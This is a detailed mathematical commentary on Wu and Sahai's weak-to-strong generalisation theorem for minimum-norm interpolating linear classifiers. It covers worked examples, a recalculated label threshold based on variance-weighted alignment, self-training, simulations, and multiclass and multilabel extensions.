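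To convert the loss from using weak labels into a threshold for *u*, we need to know how fast the teacher's alignment falls as *n* grows. In their proof, Wu and Sahai define the alignment as the teacher's weight on *x*₁ divided by the length of its weight vector, and find that this ratio is of order *n*^((1 − *q*_weak − *r*_weak)/2), up to logarithmic factors. The next section covers whether this ratio is the right quantity to use.

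Substituting this value for ρ, the condition that *m*ρ² be much larger than *s* becomes

*u* > *q*_weak + *r*_weak − (1 − *r*),

and the condition that λ_F²·*m*ρ² be much larger than *d* becomes

*u* > *q*_weak + *r*_weak − τ_strong, where τ_strong = *p* + 1 − 2(*q* + *r*).

The published theorem combines them. Its hypotheses are as follows:

- The teacher is the minimum-norm interpolator of *n* correctly labelled examples, and the student is the minimum-norm interpolator of *m* = *n*^*u* weakly labelled ones.
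- The true label is the sign of a single favoured feature of the student.
- The two sets of features follow the subset ensemble.
- *q* + *r* > *u* and *q*_weak + *r*_weak > 1.
- *u* < (*p* + 1 + *q* + *r* − *q*_weak − *r*_weak)/2.

Under these hypotheses, as *n* goes to infinity, the student's error on new inputs

- tends to 0 if *u* > *q*_weak + *r*_weak − min{1 − *r*, τ_strong}, and
- tends to 1/2 if *u* < *q*_weak + *r*_weak − min{1 − *r*, τ_strong}.

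The theorem holds whether or not the teacher is close to random guessing. To meet all three requirements, Wu and Sahai add the condition τ_weak < 0, where τ_weak = *p*_weak + 1 − 2(*q*_weak + *r*_weak). This condition applies the clean-label threshold to the teacher. The subset ensemble guarantees that the student can represent the teacher, so that requirement needs no further condition.

The sum *q*_weak + *r*_weak measures how weakly the teacher's features favour the true direction. In the published formula, raising this sum by 0.1 multiplies the required number of labels by *n*^0.1. Making the student's features favour the true direction more strongly lowers the required number of labels, but only until τ_strong reaches 1 − *r*. Beyond that point, the difficulty is telling *x*₁ apart from the other *s* − 1 favoured features, and their variance doesn't affect how hard that is.

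The condition *q* + *r* > *u* means that λ_F·*m* is much smaller than *d*, as the approximation for the student's weights requires. The condition *q*_weak + *r*_weak > 1 is the equivalent condition for the teacher and its *n* examples. Wu and Sahai impose the upper limit on *u* for technical reasons, though they believe it is essentially tight.

The threshold must lie below *q* + *r*; otherwise no number of labels can both satisfy the hypotheses and lead to success. Wu and Sahai give *p* + 1 > *q* + *r* + *q*_weak + *r*_weak as a sufficient condition. This suffices when τ_strong is the smaller term in the minimum, but when 1 − *r* is smaller, the threshold is below *q* + *r* only if *q*_weak + *r*_weak < 1 + *q*, which does not follow from their condition. For example, with strong exponents (3, 0.3, 0.9) and *q*_weak + *r*_weak = 1.4, their inequality holds, but success requires *u* above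 1.3 and the theorem covers only *u* below 1.2.

### What is new in the proof

The proof follows the same plan as the one for correct labels, where removing *x*₁ from the matrix XXᵀ before inverting it was enough. Weak labels are harder to handle because each one depends on every feature the teacher gives weight to, and there may be millions of these.

Wu and Sahai reduce the number of directions in the teacher's score to three by rotating the axes. The student's favoured directions all have the same variance, so a rotation among them does not change the distribution of the inputs, and the same holds for the unfavoured directions. After a suitable rotation, the teacher's score depends only on *x*₁, one favoured direction that combines all the teacher's errors along favoured directions, and one unfavoured direction that combines the rest.

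Let X_R be the part of the data that lies in these three directions, and let B be the matrix XXᵀ calculated without them. Because the features are Gaussian, B is independent of the weak labels. The Woodbury formula, an exact identity for the inverse of a matrix after a small addition, then gives

(XXᵀ)⁻¹ = B⁻¹ − B⁻¹X_R(I + X_Rᵀ B⁻¹X_R)⁻¹X_Rᵀ B⁻¹.

The student's weight on a feature depends on the product **z**ᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹**y**, where **z** lists that feature's scaled values on the *m* inputs and **y** lists the weak labels. The first term of the formula contributes **z**ᵀB⁻¹**y**. The Hanson-Wright inequality bounds the probability that a product of this form, with random vectors and a fixed matrix, is far from its mean. For *x*₁ the mean is of order ρ*m*/*d*, and the typical deviation is of order √*m*/*d*. The mean is much larger than the typical deviation if ρ is much larger than 1/√*m*, which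 is the coin-toss criterion again.

The proof has to show that the second term, a correction, is small compared with the signal. Wu and Sahai's bound guarantees this if √λ_F·*m*/*d* is much smaller than ρ. With their value for ρ, this condition is exactly the upper limit on *u*.

The upper and lower bounds differ by logarithmic factors. These factors grow more slowly than any power of *n*, so they do not change the threshold, but the theorem does not determine what happens when *u* equals the threshold.

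### A worked example

In this example, the student has the exponents (2, 0.6, 0.8) from the worked case in the previous section, the teacher has the exponents (1.6, 1.1, 0.3), and *n* = 10,000.

| | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 million | 2.5 million |
| Favoured features | 1,585 | about 16 |
| Variance of a favoured feature | 251 | 6.3 |
| *q* + *r* | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| τ | 0.2 | −0.2 |

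Because τ is negative, the teacher's accuracy tends to 50%. For the student, 1 − *r* and τ_strong are both 0.2, so the published threshold is *u* = 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, or about 63,000 weak labels at *n* = 10,000. The technical upper limit of 1.5 has no effect here because the hypotheses already restrict *u* to values below 1.4. According to the theorem, the student should fail at *u* = 1.1 (*m* = 25,119) and succeed at *u* = 1.3 (*m* = 158,489).

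With the alignment the proof uses, ρ is *n*^(−0.2), about 0.16, which would make the teacher right 55% of the time. The 25,119 labels are then equivalent to 631 correct labels, fewer than the 1,585 favoured directions among which the student has to find *x*₁. The 158,489 labels are equivalent to 3,981 correct ones. With the factor √(2/π) included, the student's accuracy is 61% with 25,119 labels and 73% with 158,489.

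So there is no sharp change at the threshold when *n* is 10,000. The two cases separate only slowly as *n* grows. At *n* = 10¹² the same formula gives 54% for *u* = 1.1 and 87% for *u* = 1.3, with the teacher at 50.1%.

Even in the failing case, the student is more accurate than the teacher. With these features, it overtakes a teacher with near-chance accuracy at about 5,000 labels, far below either value of *m*. In the theorem, failure means that the student's accuracy also tends to 50%, though more slowly than the teacher's.

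### Other ways to use the same data

The procedure uses *n* true labels and *m* unlabelled inputs. Wu and Sahai make two further claims about simpler procedures, each of which uses only part of these data.

If the student trains directly on the *n* true labels, it fails whenever τ_strong is negative. For example, when *p* = 2, *q* + *r* = 1.55 and *r* = 0.5, τ_strong is −0.1 and the student's accuracy tends to 50%, though it is still about 65% at *n* = 10,000. A teacher with exponents (1.5, 1.0, 0.3) trained on the same labels has τ_weak = −0.1, so its accuracy also tends to 50%. But the published threshold for the student is 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, and *u* = 1.5 satisfies all the hypotheses. A student trained on *n*^1.5 labels from this teacher would therefore approach 100% accuracy, although neither model can learn the task from the *n* true labels alone.

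Everything the teacher has learned about the labels comes from the same *n* examples, so it adds no information of its own. It helps by labelling the unlabelled inputs, which lets the student train on them. The student has good features but too few labels to find *x*₁ with them. The teacher's labels are only slightly more accurate than random guessing, but there are enough of them to make up for the shortage.

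The other claim is that principal component analysis cannot recover the favoured directions even from all *n* + *m* inputs. Its success depends on the number of features divided by the product of sample size and favoured variance, as Shen, Shen and colleagues (2013) showed in *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions*. Since *m* is much larger than *n*, this quantity is approximately

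*c* = *d*/(*m*·λ_F) = *n*^(*q*+*r*−*u*).

According to Fan and Wang (2015), in *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, the cosine of the angle between an estimated direction and the true one tends to 1/√(1 + *c*) for Gaussian data when *c* has a finite limit. The hypothesis *q* + *r* > *u* makes *c* grow without limit, so the angle approaches 90 degrees. In the worked example with *u* = 1.3, *c* is 2.5 and the angle is about 58 degrees. This figure is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a few favoured directions with distinct variances, while the bi-level ensemble has many with equal variances.

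The failure is limited, because a direction can be far from the true one and still predict well. The student's weight vector in this example makes an angle of about 85 degrees with the *x*₁ axis. Most of its length lies in millions of unfavoured directions, along each of which new inputs vary little. Similarly, when an estimated principal direction is 58 degrees from the true one, the favoured features still account for about 99% of the variance of its score on new inputs, because their variance is 251 times that of the others.

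This suggests a rival method that neither claim rules out. One could estimate the 1,585 leading directions from the unlabelled inputs, then train a classifier on the 10,000 true labels using only those directions. If the formula for the angle carries over to many equal variances, it would be right about 85% of the time without a teacher. Where the student succeeds, λ_F²·*m* is much larger than *d*, so the leading directions should predict the favoured features well. The theorem thus proves that a student can learn from nearly random weak labels, but not that weak labels are the best use of the unlabelled inputs.

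## Testing the theorem: limiting cases, simulations and assumptions

If a teacher makes almost no mistakes, training on its labels should be almost the same as training on correct ones. The published theorem covers such teachers as well as nearly random ones, but its threshold fails this simple test.

### A teacher that is almost always right

If the student from the worked example keeps its exponents of (2, 0.6, 0.8) and the teacher's change from (1.6, 1.1, 0.3) to (1.9, 1.1, 0.3), then at *n* = 10,000 the teacher's favoured variance rises from 6.3 to 100, and τ_weak rises from −0.2 to 0.1. By the same paper's theorem for correct labels, the new teacher's error tends to 0, whereas the old teacher's tends to 1/2. But the published threshold depends on the teacher only through *q*_weak + *r*_weak, which is 1.4 for both teachers, so it stays at *u* = 1.2.

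With *n*^1.1 labels, a student of the better teacher should guess at random. The better teacher's labels are nearly all correct, and with correct labels the same student needs only *u* > 0.8 to reach 100% accuracy.

A few badly placed errors cannot do that much damage. The student's weights are a linear function of the labels, and the label vector is the correct labels plus corrections. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the corrections have length 2√(ε*m*), compared with √*m* for the whole vector. Whatever their pattern, they change the score by at most about 2√ε·λ_F·*m*/*d* through the favoured features and 2√ε·√(*m*/*d*) through the unfavoured ones. The first amount is a small fraction of the survival, and the second is a small fraction of the sampling noise. As ε goes to zero, the student must therefore succeed wherever correct labels would have sufficed.

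Wu and Sahai compared their threshold with the one for correct labels in only one direction. They confirmed that whenever *m* weak labels are enough, *m* correct labels would be enough too, but a threshold that is too high would also pass this check.

### Which vector to normalise

The trouble comes from the value used for the teacher's alignment. Write the teacher's *i*-th feature as √λᵢ·*g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ has variance 1, and let *f*ᵢ be the teacher's weight on it. The weak label is the sign of

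Σ √λᵢ·*f*ᵢ·*g*ᵢ,

so the correlation between the teacher's score and *g*₁, which defines the true label, is

ρ = √λ₁·*f*₁ / √(Σ λᵢ·*f*ᵢ²).

This is the first entry of the vector Λ^(1/2)*f* (each weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its feature) after the vector is scaled to length 1. The proof in the appendix of Wu and Sahai scales *f* itself to length 1 and uses *f*₁/‖*f*‖. The two values are equal only if all the features have the same variance.

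The difference can be large. Suppose a teacher puts a weight of 1 on each of 100 features, the first with variance 100 and the other 99 with variance 1. Then *f*₁/‖*f*‖ is 0.1, which would imply an accuracy of 53%. But the first feature contributes 10·*g*₁ to the score, and the other 99 together contribute noise with a standard deviation of 9.95, so the correlation is 0.71 and the teacher is right 75% of the time.

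For the teacher in the theorem, the weight on *x*₁ is of order √λ_F·*n*/*d*, and the unfavoured weights have a combined length of about √(*n*/*d*), all in the teacher's own quantities. Their ratio is √(λ_F·*n*/*d*), or *n*^((1 − *q*_weak − *r*_weak)/2), which is the value in the proof. In the score, *x*₁ brings in another factor of √λ_F, while the unfavoured features bring in a factor of about 1. The ratio of signal to noise is then

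λ_F·√(*n*/*d*) = *n*^(τ_weak/2).

So ρ is of order *n*^(τ_weak/2) when τ_weak is negative, and approaches 1 when τ_weak is positive. The theorem assumes *q*_weak + *r*_weak > 1, and the published value goes to zero for every teacher that satisfies this condition, including those the paper elsewhere proves to be accurate.

This looks like a slip in one step, and only the value substituted for ρ has to change. The paper's definition of survival already contains the factor √λᵢ. The earlier formula for the student's accuracy in terms of ρ is also correct, because ρ there denotes the correlation of the scores.

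The latest listed version of Wu and Sahai's paper dates from 31 January 2025, and no erratum seems to have appeared. The revised threshold below was recalculated from the paper's definitions and is not a published correction. It uses the same approximations as the earlier sketches and is not a full proof.

### The revised threshold

The student succeeds if *m*ρ² is much larger than *s* and λ_F²·*m*ρ² is much larger than *d*. With ρ² of order *n*^(−max{0, −τ_weak}), these conditions become

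*u* > *r* + max{0, −τ_weak} and *u* > 2(*q* + *r*) − *p* + max{0, −τ_weak}.

Since *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*) and 2(*q* + *r*) − *p* = 1 − τ_strong, they combine into

*u* > 1 − min{1 − *r*, τ_strong} + max{0, −τ_weak}.

The first two terms give the threshold for correct labels, and the last raises it when the teacher is inaccurate. This last term is zero for any teacher whose error tends to zero, as it should be in the limiting case.

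The published threshold is higher than this by

min{*p*_weak − *q*_weak − *r*_weak, *q*_weak + *r*_weak − 1}.

Both terms are positive, the first by the definition of the bi-level ensemble and the second by hypothesis. Any *u* above the published threshold is therefore also above the revised one, so the success half of the theorem still holds. The failure half does not hold for *u* between the two thresholds, where the published theorem gives a limiting student error of 1/2 and the recalculation gives 0.

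The worked example falls in this band. The table uses the teacher with exponents (1.6, 1.1, 0.3) again.

| | Published alignment | Variance-weighted alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment at *n* = 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Teacher's accuracy | 55% | 62% |
| Threshold for *u* | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Student's accuracy, *u* = 1.1 | 61% | 72% |
| Student's accuracy, *u* = 1.3 | 73% | 86% |
| Student's accuracy, *u* = 1.1, *n* = 10¹² | 54% | 87% |
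| Student's accuracy, *u* = 1.3, *n* = 10¹² | 87% | 99% |

The student's figures include both sources of contamination and the factor √(2/π). With a single source of contamination and all constants set to one, the ratio at *u* = 1.3 and *n* = 10,000 would be *n*^0.15, or about 4, and the accuracy would be about 92%.

With the variance-weighted alignment, accuracy at *u* = 1.1, the earlier example of failure, rises with *n* instead of falling. The student succeeds at every value of *u* that the procedure and the theorem's hypotheses allow, because the procedure already assumes *u* > 1.

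The main qualitative claim is stronger as a result, because a teacher whose accuracy tends to 50% can still train a student whose accuracy tends to 100%, with fewer labels than stated in the paper. In the earlier case where neither model could learn from the *n* correct labels alone, the threshold drops from 1.4 to 1.2.

### Can a model learn from its own labels?

Wu and Sahai conclude from their theorem that the strong model cannot improve by training on its own labels. If teacher and student have the same features, the published threshold allows success only when τ_strong is positive, and then the model already generalises from the *n* correct labels. This conclusion depends on the published alignment, and the recalculation reverses it.

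The student from that earlier case (*p* = 2, *q* + *r* = 1.55, *r* = 0.5 and τ = −0.1) can label fresh inputs itself and train again from zero weights on those labels alone. The revised threshold is then 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, and values of *u* between 1.2 and 1.5 satisfy all the theorem's hypotheses. With *n*^1.3 self-labelled inputs, the retrained model's error tends to 0.

At *n* = 10,000, the first model is about 65% accurate. Retraining it on 25,119 self-labelled inputs lowers its accuracy to 61%, while retraining it on 158,489 raises it to about 73%. Retraining on around 50,000 leaves its accuracy unchanged.

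The second model can improve on the first even though the new labels contain no new information about the truth, because the new inputs contain information about which directions have high variance, and the interpolator uses it. If the first model's weights are *f*, its labels follow the direction Λ^(1/2)*f*, and a second model trained on them has average weights proportional to Λ*f*. Each round thus multiplies the weights by the variances again. In this example, the weight on *x*₁ grows by a factor of λ_F, about 63, relative to the weight on every unfavoured feature. Sampling noise removes some of this gain, or all of it if there are too few labels.

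Repeating the process with *n*^*u* fresh inputs each round keeps improving the model as long as *u* is above 1.1, the threshold for correct labels. Three rounds at *u* = 1.15 would therefore achieve what one round cannot. This is nearly the same as power iteration, which finds the leading direction of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

The inputs must be fresh, as in the original procedure, and the truth must lie in a high-variance direction. If the truth lay in a low-variance direction, each round would suppress it just as it now suppresses the noise.

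A related effect was already known in self-distillation, where a model is trained on its own predictions. According to Wu and Sahai's summary, Mobahi and colleagues (2020) studied this in kernel regression, a form of regression based on similarities between inputs. They found that self-distillation accentuates the larger eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between training inputs, and that this has a regularising effect. In the theorem's regime, this matrix, XXᵀ, is close to a multiple of the identity, so its eigenvalues are nearly equal and there is little to accentuate. The reweighting therefore has to come from new inputs. In both results, though, a second round of learning gives more weight to directions that the representation already weights heavily.

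Wu and Sahai make a similar point when comparing their model with others, writing that weak-to-strong generalisation works when successive learning steps purify the true direction and contract false ones. That describes self-training in their own model rather well, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that self-training cannot help.

### What the simulations can settle

Wu and Sahai also simulated the procedure, with *n* = 50 correct labels. In each setting they trained eight teachers and ran 16 student trials per teacher. They tried five values of *u* from 1 to 1.3, which gives between 50 and 162 weak labels, and measured accuracy on 100 new inputs. The teachers' accuracy was close to chance, while the students improved as the number of weak labels grew. Students trained on the same number of correct labels did better still. Wu and Sahai report that the theory correctly predicted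 where weak-to-strong generalisation occurred.

These runs cannot distinguish the published threshold from the revised one, because no tested value of *u* lies between the two. In three of the four settings for the interpolator, the teacher has exponents (1.4, 0.9, 0.5). Its favoured variance is *n*^(1.4 − 0.9 − 0.5) = *n*⁰ = 1, so none of its features is favoured. The definition of the ensemble excludes this borderline case. Weighting by variance changes nothing for such a teacher, so both formulas give the same threshold.

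In the fourth setting, the student has exponents (2, 0.9, 0.4) and the teacher has (1.4, 0.9, 0.4). The thresholds are 0.9 and 0.8, both below the tested range, so both formulas predict success. However, the caption lists this setting as a predicted failure, while the matching figure for a different training rule lists the same exponents as a predicted success. One of the captions is presumably a misprint, but as printed this panel can't count as a confirmed failure.

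Even without these problems, 50 examples would be far too few to locate a threshold in *u*. The theorem omits constant factors, and at *n* = 50 these change *u* by as much as the effects in question. Doubling the number of labels raises *u* by log 2/log 50, or 0.18, while the whole tested range is 0.3. Leaving out a factor of π/2 in the number of labels moves the apparent threshold by 0.12.

An experiment has to vary *n* with *u* held constant, because failure in the theorem means that accuracy falls towards 50% as *n* grows. Adding labels at a fixed *n* is the wrong experiment because it raises the student's accuracy on both sides of the threshold.

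The almost-correct teacher from the start of this section would make a good test case. For *u* = 1.1, the formula with the published alignment puts the student at 63% when *n* is 100 and 62% when *n* is 1,000. With the variance-weighted alignment, it gives about 73% and 79%. The simulation at *n* = 1,000 needs about 2,000 weak labels and a million features, which an ordinary workstation can handle.

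Wu and Sahai also simulated a classifier that averages the inputs with a given label, which approximates the first few steps of gradient descent. It did significantly better than the interpolator, a result that doesn't depend on the threshold. They take its better performance as support for the common practice of stopping training early.

The formula for survival suggests why. With μ = λ_F·*m*/*d*, exact interpolation divides the surviving signal by 1 + μ but leaves the contamination from unfavoured features about the same. Averaging avoids this loss. Under the theorem's hypotheses, μ goes to zero as *n* grows and the two classifiers become equivalent, but μ is not small at *n* = 50. In the setting with student exponents (2, 0.6, 0.6), μ rises from about 0.5 with 50 labels to 1.5 with 162, so interpolation loses up to 60% of the signal. The two largest values of *u* in that setting also exceed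 *q* + *r* = 1.2, so the theorem does not cover them.

### Gaussian features

The formula that turns survival and contamination into an accuracy assumes Gaussian features. This use of the assumption is fairly harmless, because with very many features of comparable size the noise in the score will be close to Gaussian anyway.

The proof depends more heavily on the Gaussian assumption when it rotates the axes so that the teacher's score lies in three directions. Independent Gaussian features of equal variance remain independent after rotation, so the components in the remaining directions are independent of the weak labels. Other distributions lack this property. For example, if two independent features are each +1 or −1, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new features proportional to their sum and difference. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because the difference must be 0 whenever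 the sum is 2 or −2. With such features, the data left after removing the directions that determine the labels would still depend on the labels.

Wu and Sahai suggest relaxing the assumption to vector-subgaussian features, whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones in any direction. Rotation preserves this property but does not restore independence, so the proof would need a new argument at this step.

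For a single classifier, benign overfitting also occurs with other distributions. Hashimoto and colleagues cover a broad class of mixture distributions, in which each class forms a cloud of points around its own centre. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, extends their work by including an intercept, a constant added to every score. Benign overfitting still occurs, but the intercept creates extra constraints on the covariance of the features. These constraints are strongest with noisy labels and can raise the number of dimensions needed.

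The toy student has no intercept and does not need one, because its features have mean zero and its two classes are equally common. Classifiers on real networks usually have an intercept, and weak labels are noisy, so Kondo's constraints could matter for them. But neither analysis includes a teacher, so neither extends the weak-to-strong theorem.

### The variance of the teacher's errors

The subset ensemble lets the student represent the teacher. Less obviously, it also guarantees that the same features are unfavoured in both models. The student copies little of the teacher's error only because of this second property.

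To see how much depends on this, suppose that the direction of the teacher's error has variance λ_M in the student's features. The student learns each part of the teacher's score in proportion to its variance, so even without sampling noise its ratio of signal to error is at most

(λ_F/λ_M) · ρ/√(1 − ρ²).

In the worked example λ_F is 251 and ρ/√(1 − ρ²) is 0.40, so the ratio is 100/λ_M.

| Variance of the teacher's error direction (λ_M) | Highest accuracy the student can reach |
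|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 251, the same as the true direction | 62%, the same as the teacher |

Above 251, the student would be worse than its teacher, because it would magnify the error more than the truth.

Wu and Sahai expect this kind of imitation if the model has a third, intermediate level of variance. With enough weak labels, the student would then also learn the teacher's error direction. They also expect weak-to-strong generalisation to remain possible, over a range that widens as the intermediate variance falls. They have not proved this, but the ratio above is consistent with it.

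A real strong model may not satisfy this assumption. Pretraining can lead a large network to represent many things strongly, possibly including the superficial cue that misleads a smaller one. For a student to outperform its teacher by this mechanism, its features must favour the truth over the teacher's particular mistakes, not just over an average direction. The toy model does not distinguish these two requirements because it gives all unfavoured directions the same variance.

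### The direction of the true label

The theorem's jump from chance to perfect accuracy corresponds to a PGR of 1, which experiments rarely show. One of the two reasons Wu and Sahai give is that *n* is finite. In the worked example at *u* = 1.3, the teacher's accuracy is 62%, the student's is 86%, and the same student trained on correct labels reaches 94%, so PGR is about 0.7 even though its limit is 1.

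The other is the imperfect match between real labels and high-variance directions, which limited accuracy to 75% in an earlier example. In general, if a share κ of the true score's variance lies in favoured directions and the student learns only that part, its accuracy can't exceed

1/2 + arcsin(√κ)/π.

The ceiling is 97% for κ = 0.99 and 90% for κ = 0.9. More labels do not raise it while *u* stays within the theorem's range.

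A heuristic calculation in the appendix of Wu and Sahai gives a stricter condition than this. It implies that the true label must essentially follow one favoured feature, and that spreading it over even two makes perfect accuracy impossible. For a label equal to the sign of *x*₁ + *x*₂, with both features favoured, their bound on the ratio is √2, which caps accuracy at 80%.

This cannot be right when the two features have the same variance, because rotating the axes then turns *x*₁ + *x*₂ into a multiple of a single favoured feature, and the original theorem applies. The calculation is wrong because it adds up the noise one feature at a time and so omits the cross terms, through which the two features' deviations from the true score cancel exactly in this case. The necessary condition is the weaker one, that almost all of the true score lies within the favoured directions.

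Equal variance does matter, though. If the two features had variances of 100 and 25, a student in this regime would learn them in the ratio 4 to 1 instead of equally, and its accuracy would level off at about 83%. With several levels of variance, a student could also learn a highly favoured part of the truth from few labels and a less favoured part only from many, which would produce the intermediate accuracies that Wu and Sahai expect.

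The relation between the target and the high-variance directions matters just as much in regression, but its effects there are less regular. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) analyses minimum-norm interpolation with a spike, meaning a direction of unusually high variance. Even when the target is aligned with the spike and the linear model is correct, strengthening the spike can make overfitting first catastrophic and then benign. When the model is misspecified, overfitting often never becomes benign. In the toy classifier, by contrast, raising the favoured variance never does harm within the theorem's range, because only the sign of the score matters.

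### The upper limit on the number of labels

The last hypothesis to check is the technical upper limit on *u*, which keeps √λ_F·*m*/*d* much smaller than ρ so that the correction term in the proof is small. The limit depends on the published value of ρ, so it changes too.

With the variance-weighted value, the hypothesis is probably unnecessary for success. Another hypothesis, *q* + *r* > *u*, makes λ_F·*m* much smaller than *d*, so √λ_F·*m*/*d* is much smaller than 1/√λ_F. The student can succeed only if λ_F²·*m*ρ² is much larger than *d*, which under the same hypothesis means that ρ is much larger than 1/√λ_F. The correction is therefore small whenever the student has enough labels to succeed.

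That leaves *q* + *r* > *u* as the main limit. In the worked example, it restricts the theorem to fewer than about 400,000 weak labels, while the student has 100 million features. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once the labels far outnumber the features. The theorem does not describe what happens between 400,000 labels and that point.

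## From two classes to many

The binary theorem applies to classifiers with two classes. For classifiers with more than two, Wu and Sahai have proved only part of the corresponding result, and how much they can prove depends on the format of the labels.

### Two kinds of label

In a multiclass problem, each input belongs to exactly one class, whereas in a multilabel problem it can belong to any number of classes, so a photograph may show a dog, a car, both or neither. In the toy model, both kinds of label come from the same *k* favoured features, one per class. The multiclass label is the class whose feature is largest, and the multilabel entry for class *j* is the sign of *x*ⱼ.

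Take four classes and an input whose defining features, scaled to variance 1, are (0.3, 1.2, −0.5, 0.8).

| Format | Label vector |
|---|---|
| Multiclass, as a one-hot vector | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| The same, with 1/*k* subtracted | (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25) |
| Multilabel | (+1, +1, −1, +1) |

The learner trains *k* minimum-norm interpolators, one for each entry in the label vector. With multiclass data, it first subtracts 1/*k* from each entry so that the labels average zero, then predicts the class with the highest score. With multilabel data, it predicts the sign of each score.

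### How many classes correct labels can support

Let the number of classes grow with the number of examples, *k* = *n*^*t*, with *t* below *r* so that all the defining features are favoured. Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, conjectured from a heuristic calculation how fast *k* can grow before learning fails. Wu and Sahai proved the conjecture in their multiclass paper, and their weak-to-strong paper sharpened the failure rate. For *q* + *r* > 1, the student's error on new inputs

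- tends to 0 if *t* < min{1 − *r*, τ}, and
- is 1 − Θ(1/*k*) if *t* > min{1 − *r*, τ}.

Θ(1/*k*) means that accuracy is of the order of 1/*k*, as with random guessing. In the worked case, where *r* = 0.8, τ = 0.2 and *n* = 10,000, the limit is 10,000^0.2, or about six classes if all constants are set to one. The partial proof by Subramanian and colleagues also required *t* to be below both *p* − 2 and 2*q* + *r* − 2. Both bounds are zero in this case, so the proof did not cover it even for a fixed number of classes.

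The limit follows from the earlier calculation with one change. The label vector for a class now has only about *n*/*k* large entries, one for each positive example. In those examples the defining feature averages *c*ₖ, the expected largest of *k* standard Gaussian variables, which grows only like √(2 log *k*). Survival therefore falls by a factor of about *k*. Contamination falls by only √*k*, because it comes from random signs that partly cancel. Leaving out logarithms,

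(survival/contamination)² ≈ (*n*/*k*) / (*s* + *d*/λ_F²),

which is the two-class formula with *n*/*k* in place of *n*. For the ratio to grow, *t* must be below both 1 − *r* and τ. As Subramanian and colleagues point out, a learner that succeeds with two classes can also succeed with *k* if it gets *k* times as many examples while the features stay the same.

The correct class must also score higher than the *k* − 1 others. Its feature typically exceeds the runner-up's by about 1/√(2 log *k*), while the largest of *k* noise terms is about √(2 log *k*). Both change more slowly than any power of *n*, so they do not change the limit, but they reduce accuracy at realistic sizes. With all constants included, the ratio in the worked case falls from 1.4 for two classes to 1.1 for six. Accuracy falls from 80% to just over 50%, compared with 17% for guessing among six classes.

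A variant in Wu and Sahai's multiclass paper separates the effect of having few positive labels from the effect of having many competing classes. Several classes can be right for an input, but each training example reveals only one of them, chosen at random. At test time the learner answers yes or no for each class, so the classes do not compete. Their sketch gives the same limit on *k* as for multiclass data, so the shortage of positive labels is enough to produce the limit.

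Exact interpolation can lower the limit further. When *q* + *r* < 1, where regression succeeds, the interpolator works only for *t* < min{1 − *r*, *p* − 1}. Wu and Sahai show that averaging the positive examples of each class works up to min{1 − *r*, τ}. With exponents (1.2, 0.2, 0.6) and *n* = 10,000, that is about 6 classes for interpolation and 40 for averaging. The limits differ because interpolation makes survival level off, as described earlier, while averaging does not. With two classes the ratio grows despite this levelling-off, but with many classes the signal is too weak to withstand the loss.

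### Why failure looks like guessing

Beyond the limit, the scores are almost pure noise, and the classifier picks the right class only if that class's noise exceeds the noise of every other class. Each of these *k* − 1 comparisons is close to a coin toss. If they were independent, the success rate would be about 2^(−(*k*−1)), but they all involve the right class's noise, so any two have a correlation of about 1/2. If the *k* noise terms were independent and identically distributed, the right class would have the largest with probability exactly 1/*k*.

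In the trained classifier, the correlations are only approximately 1/2 and a little signal remains, so the symmetry argument isn't a proof. Wu and Sahai fill the gap with a bound on the maximum of correlated Gaussian variables. If *N* standard Gaussians have pairwise correlations of at most γ, the probability that all of them are below zero is at most of order

*N*^(1 − 1/γ) · (log *N*)^(1/(2γ) − 1).

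For γ = 1/2 this is 1/*N*, which matches the symmetric case. For γ = 0.8 it falls only about as fast as *N*^(−1/4), since strongly correlated variables tend to be low together. The bound also holds for a threshold slightly above zero, which accounts for the leftover signal.

The improvement is small in itself. The multiclass paper had already shown that accuracy beyond the limit is at most 1/*k*^(1−o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero, and the new bound removes the o(1) from the exponent. This doesn't change how many weak labels a student needs, but it could help prove, as part of a multiclass weak-to-strong theorem, that a failing student does no better than guessing.

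### Weak labels for each class separately

Wu and Sahai prove a weak-to-strong theorem for multilabel data. The teacher fits *k* interpolators to *n* correctly labelled examples. It then labels each of *m* fresh inputs with the signs of its *k* scores, and the student fits *k* interpolators to these weak labels. The theorem requires both models to favour all *k* defining features. Each class is then a nearly independent binary problem with *m* full-sized labels, about half of them positive, which avoids the shortage of positives.

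The published threshold for *u* is the same as in the binary theorem. For a fixed number of classes, the two-class correction applies to each class.

A growing number of classes causes a separate difficulty, because the theorem counts a prediction as correct only if all *k* labels are right. Wu and Sahai argue that *k* may grow as a power of *n*, because a guarantee that covers all *k* trained classifiers at once adds only logarithmic factors. This deals with the randomness in training, but errors on new inputs also add up across labels. If the ratio of survival to contamination is 100, each label is wrong about 0.3% of the time. With 10 labels, at most about 3% of inputs have an error. With 1,000 labels, inputs have about three errors on average. Getting every label right therefore requires the ratio to grow faster than *k*. The theorem's conditions do not guarantee this, although under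 them the share of wrong labels still goes to zero.

For the case where the student fails, the theorem proves only that the error stays bounded away from zero. The proof considers a single class and shows that if the student is guessing on it, at least one label is wrong about half the time. Wu and Sahai expect the true error to be 1 − O(2^(−*k*)), and they sketch an argument for this when *k* is fixed or grows slowly. Guessing would give this error because the *k* true labels are independent. With five labels, for example, a guesser gets them all right once in 32 attempts.

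### The missing theorem for one-hot weak labels

Wu and Sahai expect their result to extend to the ordinary multiclass case, in which the teacher outputs only its highest-scoring class, but this remains unproved. The main obstacle to a proof is calculating the average effect of the weak labels on the student's weights.

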